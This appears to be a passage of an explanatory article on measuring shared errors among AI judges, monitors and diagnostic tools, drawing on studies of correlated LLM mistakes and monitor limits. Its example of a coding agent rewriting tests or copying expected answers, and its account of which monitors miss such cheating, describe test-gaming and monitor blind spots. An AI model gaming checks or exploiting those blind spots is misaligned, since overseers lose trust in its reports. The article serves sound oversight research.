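With fewer raters, an evaluator can run a control whose true advantage is known to be zero. For an AI judge, the control can be a held-out person. For a new medical test, it can be a second run of the old test, scored by the same procedure. For a new risk marker, researchers can shuffle its values among the patients, which destroys any real information, and fit the model again. If the control also shows an advantage, at least part of the tool's measured advantage comes from the method. The tool then has to beat the control, which GPT-4-turbo failed to do on disputed summaries.

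The people who label disagreement cases should not know which tool gave which verdict. Suppose a new tool and its baseline disagree on 200 cases, where each is clearly right on 80 and the other 40 are unclear. If the labellers know which verdicts came from the new tool and decide the unclear cases in its favour, the score becomes 120 to 80, which would count as strong evidence for the new tool under McNemar's test. Im's annotators avoided this by labelling blind.

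Evaluators should also decide in advance what counts as a dispute and how they will treat any re-test results. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* advises manufacturers to describe in the study protocol how they will report, analyse and resolve discrepancies. Results can also depend on the cut-off for a dispute, so He and colleagues sorted cases by the amount of human disagreement and repeated their comparison in overlapping groups of 100 or 120. The human lead again shrank towards zero as disagreement increased, and reversed on some criteria.

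Two studies of infection tests handled disputed results differently. In October 2026, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reported re-tests of 62 discrepant results. Although 34 remained unresolved, the study also gave a revised positive agreement of 95.3%, higher than before the re-tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* published its investigation of the discrepancies but left the original performance figures unchanged. Readers could see why the tests disagreed without mistaking a correction made only to disputed results for better accuracy.

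## Errors that both tools share

Even a perfectly fair score on disagreement cases leaves out the cases where the tool and the baseline agree and are both wrong. Let s be the share of all cases that are shared errors. With d as the disagreement rate and w as the share of disagreements that the tool gets right, the error rates for yes-or-no verdicts are:

tool's error rate = s + d(1 − w)

baseline's error rate = s + dw

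Subtracting one from the other removes s, so disagreement cases cannot reveal it. Both pairs of tools below have d = 0.02 and w = 0.6:

| | Shared errors (s) | Tool's error rate | Baseline's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Pair B | 20% | 20.8% | 21.2% |

Switching to the tool removes almost a quarter of the errors in pair A and about 2% of them in pair B. If someone ran both tools and settled every disagreement correctly, 0.5% of verdicts would still be wrong in pair A and 20% in pair B.

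In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four language models search the same passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies for loan conditions with a numerical threshold, such as a maximum debt ratio. Gun then changed one rule for all four models, so that loan agreements attached to a report also counted. Each model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from 20–22%, but the disagreement rate between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Most of the rise came from reports that both models in a pair began to flag.

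The reason is that each model's answer combines the truth, an error common to all the models and an error of its own. Comparing two answers cancels the first two parts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of AI judges: one cannot detect a common error from their scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of models that simulate users, the common error made up 58% of the variance in the models' errors.

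### How often AI models fail together

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a similarity score that corrects for the agreement two models would reach through accuracy alone. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot, even as the overseers become more likely to make the same mistakes.

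Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

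More similar mistakes do not necessarily mean more shared errors, because better models make fewer mistakes in total. If two tools have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the definition of correlation gives:

s = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the expected rate of shared errors if the two models' errors are unrelated. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of cases, with a correlation of 0.2, share errors on 13.2% of cases. If both error rates fall to 10% and the correlation rises to 0.5, they share errors on 5.5%. But the second model then repeats 55% of the first one's errors, up from 44%, so it catches a smaller proportion of them.

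Larger panels of models also fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the meanings of two sentences were related, for 1,000 pairs, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these pairs too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

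Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have got those right. When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions in their own words, they all got the same 10 wrong. When the same questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, probably because at least one model in a large panel can guess correctly.

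Chen also proves that pairwise comparisons cannot show how often three or more tools fail on the same case. Suppose three tools judge the same four cases. In one trio, all three are right on the first case, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other cases. In another trio, all three are wrong on the first case, and a different single tool is wrong on each of the other cases. In both trios, each tool is wrong on two cases and each pair shares one error, but only the second trio has a case that all three tools get wrong.

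Some shared errors come from a shared assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions out of 198 that a panel of four models unanimously got wrong, and classed four of them as real shared errors. In one physics problem, all four models set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In a chemistry problem, they gave the right quantity per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. A lenient marker might have accepted their answer.

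Forecasters' errors are correlated too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one well-informed forecaster will usually surprise the others.

### A minimum that needs no labels

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures false agreement, which is how often two models accept the same false claim. If false claims are the bad cases, this is the share of bad cases that both models miss. The study tested 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims, for a total of 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

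Each model's verdict on a claim was read in two ways. The first, called the "output", was the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

Taken at face value, the outputs of two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models tended to say yes. The researchers then adjusted the thresholds so that outputs and probes accepted equally many claims:

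| | Expected if errors were unrelated | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes' advantage came almost entirely from greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. The comparison also favours the probes because the researchers trained them on labelled claims.

Pairing models from different families helped very little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on who made the models.

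A less correlated partner can also lose its advantage if it is less accurate. Suppose a tool misses 10% of bad cases. If its partner also misses 10%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, the pair leaves just over 4% of bad cases unflagged. A partner that misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.26, also leaves just over 4%.

Measuring false agreement takes labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without them:

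1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. An example is "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72".
2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims.
4. Divide by the total number of pairs.

In every pair counted in step 3, both models have accepted a false claim, regardless of which of the two claims is false. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The false agreement rate is 10%, and by counting those 6 pairs, the method shows that the rate is at least 6% without anyone checking the arithmetic.

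The method cannot detect the other four. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and, without labels, indistinguishable from two correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions.

After the adjustment for saying yes too often, the minimum captured 30–78% of false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, it captured 5–77%. A model that rarely contradicts itself will have a minimum close to zero however many errors it shares, so a low minimum doesn't show that shared errors are rare. A high minimum is reliable only if the pairs are well constructed, because a model is right to accept both claims in a pair if both are true.

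### When another monitor can help

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a monitor by the situations it cannot tell apart. Several monitors together can separate two situations if at least one of them can. A new monitor therefore adds to what the group can distinguish only if it separates two situations that all the existing monitors confuse.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and there are four possible situations:

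| Situation | Tests pass? | Agent changed the tests? | Expected answers copied into the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | Yes | No | No |
| Honest failure | No | No | No |
| Agent rewrites the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent copies the answers | Yes | No | Yes |

A monitor that checks only whether the tests passed cannot distinguish an honest fix from cheating by rewriting the tests or copying the answers. A second monitor that uses only the same test results adds nothing, even if a different company built it. A monitor that checks whether the test files changed can detect rewritten tests, but it still cannot distinguish an honest fix from copied answers. If all three monitors approve both, they share the error of approving copied answers. Distinguishing the two requires a monitor that reads the code.

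A monitor can meet this criterion without being useful. A monitor that recorded the time of day would distinguish many situations without helping anyone catch cheating, and a monitor that detects a relevant difference can still give the wrong verdict. Two monitors may also disagree because they apply different thresholds to the same information, so disagreement does not prove that a monitor adds information.

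Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor can do if it reads only one trace, which is the record of a single run. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from harmless runs and P₁ the distribution for harmful ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of traces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For any monitor that reads one trace:

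balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Let A be the set of traces the monitor approves. The monitor's specificity is P₀(A) and its recall is 1 − P₁(A), so its balanced accuracy is 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2. The difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV. If TV is 0.4, for example, balanced accuracy is at most 70%. The bound also applies to any combination of monitors that read the same trace, so adding monitors to the panel cannot raise balanced accuracy above it.

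Xu tested LLM monitors on an assistant that tells customers their stored personal details. In a harmful run, it gives a customer someone else's details. The reply looks just like a harmless one if the assistant gives another customer's delivery address, but the mistake is obvious if it gives a blood type as the address. Xu set TV by changing the share of obvious leaks.

At a TV of 0, nine LLM monitors performed at chance, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested category scored 100%, while the LLM monitors averaged 60.9%. Telling them to check the category raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer, more capable ones may come closer to the bound but cannot exceed it.

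To catch the leaks that one trace cannot reveal, Xu ran the same request again with other customers' data changed. If the reported detail changes too, it probably came from another customer. The average balanced accuracies were:

| | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Monitors given two actual runs did well only when they also had an explicit rule for comparing them. When they had the rule but only one trace, they had to predict the second run, and they stayed at chance.

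The second run works only if the monitor compares the right part of the reply. Monitors that compared just the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because harmless replies also vary from run to run.

### A better model can be a worse partner

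*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies the same reasoning to doctors who use a language model for a second opinion. It recommends that hospitals test their clinicians and the model on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record their diagnoses before seeing the model's, and the hospital compares both with a reference standard. The double-fault rate is the share of cases where both are wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts this rate equals s, but for open-ended diagnoses it also includes cases where the clinician and the model give different wrong diagnoses, which the hospital could detect by comparing them.

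In an invented example of 1,000 cases from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60 and both on 15. Unrelated errors would coincide in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%), so the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both get wrong, is about twice the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the expected rate. Checking this takes a lot of data. Even a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

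They also warn that a model can improve on average while becoming a worse partner, if its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Suppose an update to the model in their example had this effect:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone wrong | 80 | 55 |
| Model alone wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 40 |
| Model's accuracy | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Share of disagreements the model gets right (w) | 57% | 73% |

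Amoei and colleagues advise sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. If that clinician is always right, 15 errors remain with the old model and 40 with the new one, even though the new model scores better both on average and on the disagreement cases. The new model still creates fewer disagreements to settle and makes fewer mistakes that could mislead a clinician who was right.

A clinician and a model can also come to share errors by working together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. In another trial, incorrect recommendations from a model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Testing the clinician and the model separately would miss these effects, so Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit in which clinicians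 use the model.

### Ways to find and reduce shared errors

Evaluators can measure shared errors directly by labelling a random sample of the cases where the tools agree, including those where neither flags anything. Gun did this by having two leading language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read a sample of the annual reports in full. They found a threshold in 16 of 220 sampled reports where all four original models had found none. After weighting the sample and including 50 misses found in another check, Gun estimated that 5.2% of these unanimous negatives were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). About one in eight reports with a threshold were missed by all four models, so none of them could have a recall above 88%.

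All 16 sampled misses came from rules that the four models shared. In five, the relevant clause was outside the passages the models received. In another, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break and an automatic quotation check rejected their answers.

The labels may also contain shared errors. The two readers agreed on 410 of the 420 reports they read for the main sample, but as Gun acknowledges, their agreement doesn't prove that those labels are correct. The estimate also depends on the definition of a threshold, and falls to about 1% under a narrower definition.

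A random sample contains few shared errors when they are rare. Gorbett and colleagues found more by checking claims where at least one probe was close to its threshold. Of all the claims that both probes accepted, 10% were false, but among the tenth that were closest to a threshold, 23% were false. An evaluator can oversample such cases, as long as every case where the tools agree keeps some chance of selection.

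Planted cases with known answers are another way to find errors that both tools miss, but GovAI points out that they are of little use unless they resemble real cases. They can also contain accidental clues to the answer. In an early version of Xu's test, the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Two leading LLM judges had approved all 40 scenarios. Correcting the problem overturned three of Xu's findings.

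Evaluators can also try to prevent shared errors by adding tools that use different information. Changing only the model is often not enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten LLM judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. A monitor can get evidence that the others lack from a second run, the full document instead of selected passages, or a log that an agent cannot edit. Pairing models with people may also help. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other models.

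A tool with new information may still make the same mistakes, as Xu's monitors often did when they had two runs but no rule for comparing them.
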